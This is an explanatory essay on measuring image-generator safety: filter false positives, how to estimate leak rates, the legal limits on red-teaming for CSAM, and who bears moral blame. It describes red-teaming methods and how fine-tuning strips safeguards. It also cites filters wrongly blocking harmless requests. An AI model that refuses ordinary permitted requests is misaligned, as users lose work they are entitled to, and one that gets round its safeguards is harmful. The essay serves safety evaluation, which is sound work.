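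Suppressing the combinations inside the model didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on SDXL with four of the pairs. One method, designed for combinations, raised the share of prompts that didn't produce the harmful picture from 0.4% to 74% for one pair, but made much less difference to the other three. Another raised it from 11% to 66% for a different pair, but the model then drew the individual objects correctly 90% of the time instead of 95%.

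Commercial chatbots seem to have the same weakness. In tests by the Guardian, several removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits of women but refused some requests to remove a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). A nudity filter won't catch a bare head, because the harm comes from what the covering means to the woman who wears it.

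### The harmless pictures that filters block

A filter can reach 100% recall by blocking everything, so the false positive rate is as important as recall, but none of these tests reports it. OpenAI's two cards don't give the rate at which the filters block harmless requests, and Zhang and colleagues give only recall in their comparison of filters. NSFW-T, the best existing filter on their benchmark, may detect veiled insults well, or it may simply flag many prompts.

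Adding a second filter catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones, because either filter can block a picture by itself. If a prompt filter wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests and an output filter wrongly stops 3%, together they will stop nearly 5% unless their mistakes overlap. In OpenAI's April test, the prompt filter caught 60 harmful pictures that the output filter had missed, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many harmless requests it also blocked.

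Safety filters could block many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 seeks forbidden content, and the filters catch 96% of those and wrongly block 1% of the others. Out of every million requests, they would block 960 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests would therefore be harmless, even though the filters allow 99% of harmless requests.

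On one collection, raising the recall of Creţu and colleagues' detectors by six points tripled the false positive rate. The last few points of recall often add the most false positives, because the cases still being missed look very much like innocent ones.

Users therefore get refusals that make no sense to them. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the company's programming interface blocked a picture of a television aerobics show as "sexual", although ChatGPT always allowed the same request. This is one person's report, but it is consistent with a company setting its filters differently in different products.

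Dangerous pairs make over-blocking especially hard to avoid. The TwoHamsters list includes a campus with a cigarette and a car with a wine bottle. A filter that blocked every picture containing these pairs would also block an anti-smoking poster for students and a warning about drink-driving.

A developer can be stricter about some kinds of content than others. Most people would accept wrongly blocking a hundred beach pictures to stop one sexual picture of a child, but few would accept the same trade for political satire. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, and it has published a card for a separate CSAM classifier (OpenAI, 2026).

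Training the model to respond differently can also ease the conflict. In thinking mode, the model often draws an acceptable version of a forbidden request, so a user whose innocent request looks suspicious may at least get a picture, though perhaps not the one they wanted. OpenAI's test would still count that picture as safe.

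## How should a developer estimate how much gets through?

OpenAI's published leak rates for its Images 2.5 models, 1.09% and 1.41%, were measured on prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations. A developer deciding whether to release a model instead needs to know how much forbidden content will reach people in public use. Estimating that from a leak rate takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

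### Decide what the rate describes

A leak rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says which requests it covers, who makes them and how many tries each person gets. The number of tries alone can make a large difference. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each on their filtered model, 15.6% of the pictures were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. A company needs the first figure to predict how many unsafe pictures its model will make, but the second is more relevant if it is worried about people who retry.

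*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both measures. With N prompts and K pictures per prompt, let b_ik be 1 if the kth picture for prompt i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

per-picture rate = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k b_ik

per-prompt rate = (1/N) Σ_i max_k b_ik

The per-prompt rate can only rise as K grows, so nobody can interpret it without knowing K.

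Language models can give harmful answers to many more requests when each request is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so two models with the same rate on one try can differ by ten percentage points after many.

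*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three tries. Three may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time will pass all three tries 97% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates start near zero and settle only after a moderate number of repeats.

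### Correct for the judge's mistakes

The judge in these tests is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Let θ be the true share of harmful pictures, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share o of the pictures, where

o = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (o − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

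When harmful pictures are common, correcting for the judge's errors changes the estimate only slightly. Friedrich and colleagues' judge flagged 18.3% of the pictures from adversarial prompts and 1.2% of those from harmless prompts, and they attribute the 1.2% to error. If we assume that the judge's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1.2% for all prompts, the true rate for adversarial prompts is 19.3%.

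Rare harm is much harder to measure, because false alarms outnumber real cases. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pictures, it will flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer who counted every flagged picture as harmful would estimate the harmful share at about 1%, a hundred times too high.

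The formula gives the right answer only if the developer knows the false positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate is 1.1% and the developer enters 1%, the corrected share is 12 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is 0.9%, the corrected share is negative. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 pictures that people have checked by hand and found harmless, and even that isn't precise enough.

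Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where the uncertainty comes from. In the notation above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of test pictures, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful pictures that people have labelled to check the judge. Generating more test pictures shrinks only the term with n in it. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so most human labelling should go into harmless pictures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few pictures of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

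A simpler approach is to have people check every picture the judge flags. In a test of 3,000 pictures, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30, which one person could review in an afternoon. Once reviewers have removed the false positives, the developer only has to divide the share of pictures confirmed as harmful by the judge's recall.

Recall is still hard to estimate because it depends on the pictures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's recall and its false positive rate was 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for another's. Sharing error rates across models in that subject produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the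 test set changes, but only if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

That condition probably fails for leaked pictures. A picture that gets past an output filter is likely to be subtler than a typical harmful picture, so a judge's recall will be lower on leaks than on blatant examples. A developer who relies on the recall measured on blatant examples will therefore underestimate the leak rate.

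The OpenAI card says that the automated labels behind its 1.09% figure may contain errors, but it doesn't give an error rate. If the automated judge wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pictures that reached the user and caught 90% of the harmful ones, the true leak rate would be about 0.35%. If it flagged no harmless pictures but caught only 60% of the harmful ones, the true rate would be about 1.8%.

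### What zero failures proves

Developers are often tempted to report a clean test as a leak rate of zero. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n the answer is very close to 3/n. Statisticians use this as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

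| Trials, all clean | The true rate could still be as high as | Leaks per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 74,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top row probably corresponds to OpenAI's extremism test, in which neither Images 2.5 model leaked anything. If that test had only 39 prompts, as its percentages suggest, the result is compatible with a leak rate of one in 14.

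The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. But the bound assumes that the judge catches every leak. If the judge catches only 80% of leaks, a clean test of 3,000 is consistent with a rate as high as 0.125%, or 1,250 per million. The trials also have to be new, because if the developer has adjusted the filters until a set of prompts stopped leaking, a clean run on the same prompts shows only that the adjustments worked.

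Repeats of one prompt don't count as separate trials. If a developer tries 300 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always leaks or never does, the nine extra tries per prompt add no information. Finding no leaks is then still consistent with a leak rate of up to 1%, not the 0.1% limit that 3,000 separate trials would give.

The same problem affects intervals around rates above zero. Friedrich and colleagues report a rate of 15.6%, plus or minus 1.1 points, which is the margin you get by treating all 4,096 pictures as independent. But pictures from the same prompt tend to turn out alike, and accounting for this more than doubles the margin if the 256 prompts are meant to represent similar prompts.

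*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on safer text generation, uses a better method. It repeatedly draws random sets of prompts from the test, with repetition allowed, and keeps each prompt's outputs together. The spread of results across those sets gives the interval. If nothing harmful got through in the test, this method fails because every set also has a rate of zero, so the interval has zero width. A cautious developer can then divide three by the number of prompts to get an upper limit on the rate.

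### From the test set to real users

A leak rate on a test set becomes a forecast only when the developer combines it with an estimate of real traffic. If a service receives N requests, and a fraction η of them seek forbidden content, the expected number of leaks is

N × [(1 − η) × L_ordinary + η × L_adversarial]

where the two L terms are the leak rates for each kind of request. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, make a similar split for language models, estimating the chance of a violation across a whole population of users when a stated fraction of them are adversarial.

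A hypothetical service receives 100 million requests a week, and one in 1,000 is for forbidden content. In testing, forbidden content got through on 1% of adversarial prompts and on none of 3,000 ordinary prompts.

| Kind of request | Requests a week (invented) | Test result (invented) | Leaks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,900,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 to about 100,000 |
| Seeking forbidden content | 100,000 | 1% | about 1,000 |

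Nearly all the uncertainty is in the ordinary prompts, although the adversarial ones get most of the attention. To bring the upper limit for ordinary requests down to 1,000 leaks, the developer would need about 300,000 trials with no leaks. A large company could afford this, since ordinary prompts are cheap to collect and an automated judge can do most of the checking.

The overall leak rate also depends on the mix of adversarial requests. OpenAI's Sunburst had a leak rate of 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for wrongdoing. If nine in ten adversarial requests were sexual and the rest sought help with wrongdoing, the combined rate would be 0.75%. With the proportions reversed, the same product would have a combined rate of 2.6%. OpenAI's card doesn't give the real mix of requests, so outsiders can't calculate the actual combined rate.

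Now suppose the 100,000 adversarial requests come from 10,000 people who try ten times each. If every try has an independent 1% chance of producing a forbidden picture, about 960 people (9.6%) will get at least one. Creţu and colleagues used the same reasoning to count an attacker's requests. But the average would also be 1% if 2% of prompts produced a forbidden picture half the time and the rest never did. In that case, if each person repeats a single prompt, only about 200 people will succeed, and they will get about five pictures each on average. The service produces about 1,000 forbidden pictures in both cases.

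Real users also reword their requests, which can raise the chance of a harmful answer far more than repeating them does. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, keeping the meaning and not trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the chance rose from 0.02% to 45%. A developer that tests only one wording of each request may miss most of the risk.

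### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A few prompts can cause most of the harmful outputs that get through, and a small test may not include any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict from a small test how bad the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should fall close to a straight line:

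log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Extending the line predicts that one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 1.6% and one in 100,000 will exceed 8.3%. A developer can forecast trouble this way even if none of the prompts in a test of 1,000 produced a bad answer.

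When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

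The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't be true if attackers change tactics. The researchers also checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. OpenAI's April test had 3,112 prompts, and its tools make 4 billion images each week. If one in 1,000 of those images came from an adversarial request, one week's adversarial requests would outnumber the test prompts by more than 1,000 to one.

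Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which a language model can calculate directly, but a harmful answer can take many forms. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. There, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

### Making rare failures common

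Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and estimating it by plain sampling is slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes around 10 million runs.

Importance sampling is much faster. The developer alters the model so that the failure becomes more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain harmful output 1,000 times as often as the real one, each appearance counts as a thousandth. With k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

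(1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the chances that the real and altered models produce output x, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a version that alters the inputs instead of the model. They estimated how often random text would make a very small language model produce a particular next word, for words with chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method got about 65,000 runs, and the researchers used over 4 billion runs to establish the true probabilities. Importance sampling performed best. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, without needing to find an example of the rare case, came second. Both beat plain sampling, which would almost always turn up no examples at these odds.

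Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to complete harmful answers. They adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this less safe version, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would include no harmful answers 95% of the time.

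Their method requires the model's weights and some examples of the harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for examples by training the altered model directly. For simple events with chances between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this newer method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The estimates are still rough. In the smaller of the two models tested, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

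Importance sampling will usually underestimate how often the real model fails if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the real one does produce, and the results may give no sign of the error. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It pauses many half-written answers at intervals, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards the failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts each answer's weight to compensate. The paper proves that the estimate is right on average however badly the program picks which answers to copy, although bad choices make it less precise.

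Wang and colleagues also work in stages, but with prompts. They break a 1-in-100,000 event into five steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance, so they need about 100,000 runs instead of 10 million.

### What would have to hold for images

Researchers built and tested these methods mainly on language models. Wang and colleagues also tested theirs on a program that recognises handwritten digits, but none of the experiments used a text-to-image model.

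Jones and colleagues' approach would be the easiest to try, since it needs only prompts, pictures and a judge. It would work only if the highest scores for image prompts also follow a straight line. A developer could check that with a harmless concept by using 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among 100,000, then running all 100,000. The check would take a lot of computation because the developer would have to generate perhaps a hundred pictures per prompt, or 10 million in all, whereas a language model can calculate the chance of a given sentence in one pass.

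Importance sampling requires the ratio p(x)/q(x). Image models that build a picture from tokens can supply it, as language models do. Noise-removal models don't readily give the probability of a finished picture, but the developer may be able to use the probability of the starting noise instead. If the model adds no randomness after the start, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture, and the developer knows the exact distribution of the noise. The developer could then sample some noise patterns more often than others and correct for it exactly, as Wu and Hilton did with random text. Liu and colleagues' method would instead need fresh noise at every step, because otherwise all the copies of a half-finished picture would turn out identical.

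Most of these methods also need a way to tell that an output is getting closer to failure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that when a property is almost always absent, the developer has to construct a substitute measure that varies smoothly and tracks it. A judge's confidence score might work for finished pictures, but it would be less reliable for unfinished ones that are still mostly noise.

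For a closed-weight model, the developer should estimate how often harmful images get past the filters. If the developer altered the model to produce blatant violations more often, the output filter would catch most of them. The altered model would need to produce subtle violations more often, and these are harder to find. For some content, a developer also cannot lawfully make harmful outputs more common.

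### When a search finds nothing

In many safety tests, people or programs search for prompts that make the model produce harmful content, and the developer reports that they found none. This is weak evidence that no such prompts exist, and it doesn't estimate how often harmful content gets through.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but such inputs almost certainly exist, and a developer can estimate their frequency by treating the codes as random. Park and colleagues found a less extreme case in image models, which could already draw combinations that ordinary requests failed to produce. Jones and colleagues add that automated searches can miss a behaviour because they vary the wrong thing or get stuck on a mediocre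 prompt.

The better a search is at finding weaknesses, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness, and the search would find it 60% of the time if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still 29%. A developer can measure the quality of a search by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

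Yang and colleagues note that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure happens, and that an optimised prompt may be so strange that no user would type it. Searching for such inputs helps a developer discover what to fix, but the developer still needs a sample of realistic requests to estimate how much gets through.

### What a leakage report should state

A reader can't interpret a leak rate without knowing how the developer measured it. The table lists what a credible report should state and what OpenAI's Images 2.5 card gives. The card gives more than a percentage but omits much of what an outsider would need.

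| Item | What to state | OpenAI's Images 2.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Where they came from, what share is adversarial, and how many tries each one got | All adversarial, written by OpenAI; number of tries not given |
| Judge | Who or what it was, with its recall and false positive rate on similar pictures | Automated; error rates not given |
| Sample size | Numbers of prompts and pictures, separately and by category | Not given |
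| Interval | A 95% range that allows for judge error and repeated prompts, or an upper bound if nothing leaked | Not given; significance tests only |
| Model version | The exact version tested | Both models named |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and at what settings | Layers described; settings not given |

A developer can report all this in a few sentences, for example: "We ran 3,000 new adversarial prompts once each on the July version, with both filters on. Reviewers checked every picture the judge flagged and found no leaks. The judge catches about 80% of leaks, so the true rate for prompts like these could be as high as 0.125%."

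## How can a developer test for images that are illegal to make?

The leak rates discussed so far come from tests in which a model generates forbidden images and a judge counts them. Developers generally can't run these tests for CSAM, because making such an image can be a crime even if the only purpose is to check a filter. A company may therefore have to release a model without direct evidence about the harm it most wants to prevent.

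NCII is easier to test for, at least in principle, because an image only counts as NCII if the person shown didn't consent to it. A developer can recruit adult volunteers who agree to let testers use their photographs. A model that turns a volunteer's photograph into a nude image would presumably do the same with a photograph of someone who hadn't consented. Children can't give that consent, so this approach won't work for CSAM.

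### The risk to testers in the United States

OpenAI said in September 2025 that United States law makes it illegal to red-team AI models with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "even simulated". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protected companies or researchers who wanted to test whether models can produce this material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. A New York bill that OpenAI supports would have the same limit.

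David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-protection organisation Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives companies' reports of CSAM, has federal authorisation to handle it.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor" law that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter protecting testers, much as it adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either the letter or the order. The department could also make private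 agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for a whole industry.

Pfefferkorn repeated the proposal in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues that the law scares companies away from testing because it does not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

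### The United Kingdom's authorised testers

The United Kingdom has passed a law that will allow some testing, but testers don't appear to be able to use it yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that would give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The government does not seem to have made any such regulations as of early December 2026.

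The regulations can cover investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and testing whether a tool could be used to make it. Prohibited material includes CSAM, extreme pornography and some intimate images of adults. An earlier draft of the law covered only the investigation of tools for making CSAM. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers widened the draft because companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test for any of this material.

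The act doesn't specify who the testers will be. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations" (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

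Ministers will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation, and to suspend or withdraw it. They can charge testers fees to cover the scheme's costs, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office are consulting experts on conditions to stop images from leaking, limit what testers do, and protect the wellbeing of the people involved. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers won't need Parliament's approval for each tester.

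The scheme could also cover fine-tuning, which undid nearly all the protection in Creţu and colleagues' filtered models. The act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 version of the text. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers. But testing how easily an offender could adapt an open-weight model might require adapting one, which could fall under the offence. Ministers could permit such a test, because the testing defence can apply to this offence.

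The scheme will have two large gaps even when it is running. The listed offences are all in UK law, so an American company with UK authorisation could still face prosecution at home. The testing sections also permit testing but don't require it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question to the government that February about making tests compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the existing bans on CSAM and to the measures then before Parliament.

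In the European Union, member states have their own criminal laws, so a developer would have to check the rules wherever its testers and computers are. The IWF is pressing the EU to act on AI-generated CSAM, and IWF (2026) reports finding more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### What developers can do instead

AISI calls the methods most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect". Each one measures something narrower than a direct test would.

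| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benign proxy | Whether data filtering makes a similar combination harder to produce | How often the model would produce the illegal one |
| Testing each half separately | Whether the model can draw both halves | Whether it would combine them |
| Hash matching | Whether a dataset or an upload contains known abuse images | Whether a newly generated image is abusive |
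| CSAM classifier | Which new images are probably abusive | How many there are, unless its error rates are known |
| Outside testers | How models compare, in the view of independent specialists | Anything that the testers can't lawfully produce |

A benign proxy, such as Creţu and colleagues' images of children wearing glasses, works best for testing data filtering. It is much less useful for testing prompt filters, output filters and suppression training, because these target sexual content and should not react to a child in glasses. A company could therefore get an alarming result from the proxy even if its filters would block nearly every illegal request, or a reassuring result even if its filters were useless.

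It is easier for a developer to test the two concepts separately, since it can lawfully ask a model for a child in one picture and, in most places, a nude adult in another. Thorn treats a model that can draw both as capable of combining them, which is a reasonable warning. But the test can't measure how much a developer's safeguards help, because a model that can draw both gets the same result whether or not its developer has trained it to suppress the combination.

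A developer can also run written requests through the prompt filter with the image generator switched off. That shows how many requests the filter blocks, but not what the model would have generated from the ones it lets through. OpenAI avoided this problem in its April test by generating a picture for every prompt, but a developer can't lawfully do that for CSAM.

### Recognising abuse images

Hash matching compares files with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, taken from confirmed abuse images. OpenAI recommends perceptual hashes, which can still match an image after someone has resized or compressed it. In March 2025, the IWF gave Black Forest Labs access to its list of more than 2.7 million hashes (IWF, 2025). Checking training data against such a list is well worth doing, but finding no matches shows only that the data contains no detectable copies of listed images.

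NCMEC also offers a list of AI-generated CSAM, but it only helps companies find copies of images that someone has already identified.

To detect new images, companies need a classifier, and few organisations can build one. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen CSAM, and Thorn's and Google's make up most of those that platforms disclose. Because possessing CSAM is illegal, developers can't work with the data in the usual way. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material when one of their models performs badly.

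Customers can't check a classifier's accuracy on real abuse images either, so they depend on what its maker publishes. Tech Policy Press argues that makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results, and wants them to issue model cards that report performance on photographs and AI-generated images separately. Error rates measured on photographs might not apply to the images a developer's own model makes. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own CSAM image classifier.

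At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless images would produce about 400,000 false flags a week. People would have to review those flags, or the company would have to act on them without review.

A classifier also needs an image to classify, so it doesn't remove the legal obstacle to testing before release. Its main use is on live services, where it can catch images that users upload or manage to generate. In November 2026 the UK regulator, Ofcom, finalised rules that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The rules should increase demand for classifiers, and perhaps for evidence that they work.

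Small developers could easily think they have such a classifier when they don't. OpenAI offers other companies a general moderation tool with a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text. OpenAI warns that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

### What outside testers add

Outside specialists know how offenders behave, and they have less reason than the developer to want the model to pass. Black Forest Labs' outside test also showed how its models compared with rivals, which a company can't easily judge from its own results. But hiring an outside firm doesn't exempt anyone from the criminal law. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises testers in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* to copy what real offenders do while staying within the law. For CSAM, those aims conflict at the point where an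 offender would generate the image.

### Should testers have an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption argue that the ban on testing hinders only people who obey the law. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders don't have that limit. According to the UK government's memorandum, developers who can't test also can't tell when a safeguard has failed or whether a fix has worked.

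A small number of authorised tests could also make benign proxies more useful to other developers. Nobody has published a comparison of how often models produce a benign proxy and how often they produce the illegal combination it stands for, so nobody knows how to convert one rate into the other. If authorised testers measured both rates on several models and found that they rose and fell together, other developers could rely on the proxy and make no illegal images.

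The main objection is that testers would be creating abuse images. AISI says AI-generated CSAM harms real children when it depicts their likenesses, and a leaked test image could do the same harm as any other. Looking at the images can also harm the testers. An authorised scheme can reduce but not eliminate these risks by limiting who sees the images and how long anyone keeps them.

Better evidence would also require producing more of these images. Suppose testers stop as soon as the model produces one, each request is independent, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the first illegal image appears on the 100th request, the model has clearly failed, but the true rate could be between about 0.025% and 3.7%. If testers continue until they have ten images, the top of the range will be less than four times the bottom. One image will often be enough to decide whether to release a model. Comparing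 two safeguards or checking a proxy would take more, which is a reason to leave that work to very few organisations.

Offenders could also pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people whom a company employs or has under contract, but an offender could set up a company to qualify. The UK's plan to authorise organisations by name therefore seems safer, though it would be slower and could leave out independent researchers who have no stake in a developer's reputation.

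Some American politicians also see an exemption as a favour to large technology companies that they would rather punish. Pfefferkorn has met this argument in Congress. It supports drafting the exemption narrowly more than it supports having none, because a law can protect testing without protecting a company that releases an unsafe model afterwards. The greater danger is that a company runs an easy test and then advertises its government authorisation as proof of safety. Ministers could guard against that by making testers report their methods and error rates as a condition of authorisation.

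The UK government wants the power to fine authorised testers who break their conditions. The regulations will need to make clear whether those testers also lose their defence against the much more serious underlying offences. If they kept it, a company could choose to break the conditions and pay the fine.

Even good tests before release wouldn't fully show how an open-weight model might behave after people modify it. AISI warns that checks on a base model can't fully prevent misuse after release. An authorised tester could fine-tune copies of the model to see how long its safeguards last, but could try only a few of the possible changes.

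## Who is morally responsible when safeguards fail?

Even careful testing won't stop a model from producing some forbidden images, and the people they harm will want to know who is to blame. Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing the maker of Grok over sexualised images of her that users created with it. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company, formerly called xAI, denies liability partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato answers that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, and published the results.

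Courts will settle the legal side of such disputes, but the two sides also disagree about whether the maker of a tool shares the moral blame for what other people do with it.

### The people involved

A forbidden picture usually depends on decisions by several people, each of whom controls only part of the process.

| Who | What they decide | What they usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | Which pictures to collect and which to leave out | Who trains on the collection |
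| Developer | How to train the model, and whether to publish its weights | What users ask for, or what people do with published weights |
| Adapter | What to add to a finished model by fine-tuning | What the model had already learned |
| Deployer | Which filters to use and which users to ban | The training, if another company did it |
| Platform | Which models or pictures to host, and how fast to remove them | What people make elsewhere |
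| User | What to ask for, how often to try, and what to do with the result | Exactly which picture comes back |

One company can fill several of these roles. Grok's maker trains the model, offers it to the public and owns X, the social network where many of the pictures appeared, so it can't blame another company for being a careless deployer or platform.

### What makes someone blameworthy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require that the person had some control over what happened, could have known that harm might follow, and was free to act differently. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses a shorter definition from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, which says that people are to blame for harm they cause by acting faultily.

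Intention matters too, since it is worse to aim at harm than to risk it. The ability to prevent harm also matters, because a person who could easily have stopped the harm has less excuse for letting it happen.

Benefit is a more controversial basis for responsibility. An Italian court convicted three Google executives over a YouTube video of students assaulting a disabled person, but an appeal court overturned the convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people defended holding Google liable on the grounds that the damage came from its profitable business. Profit seems a good reason to make a company pay for harm, but a weaker reason to think it acted badly, since a charity could be just as careless.

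### The argument that nobody is to blame

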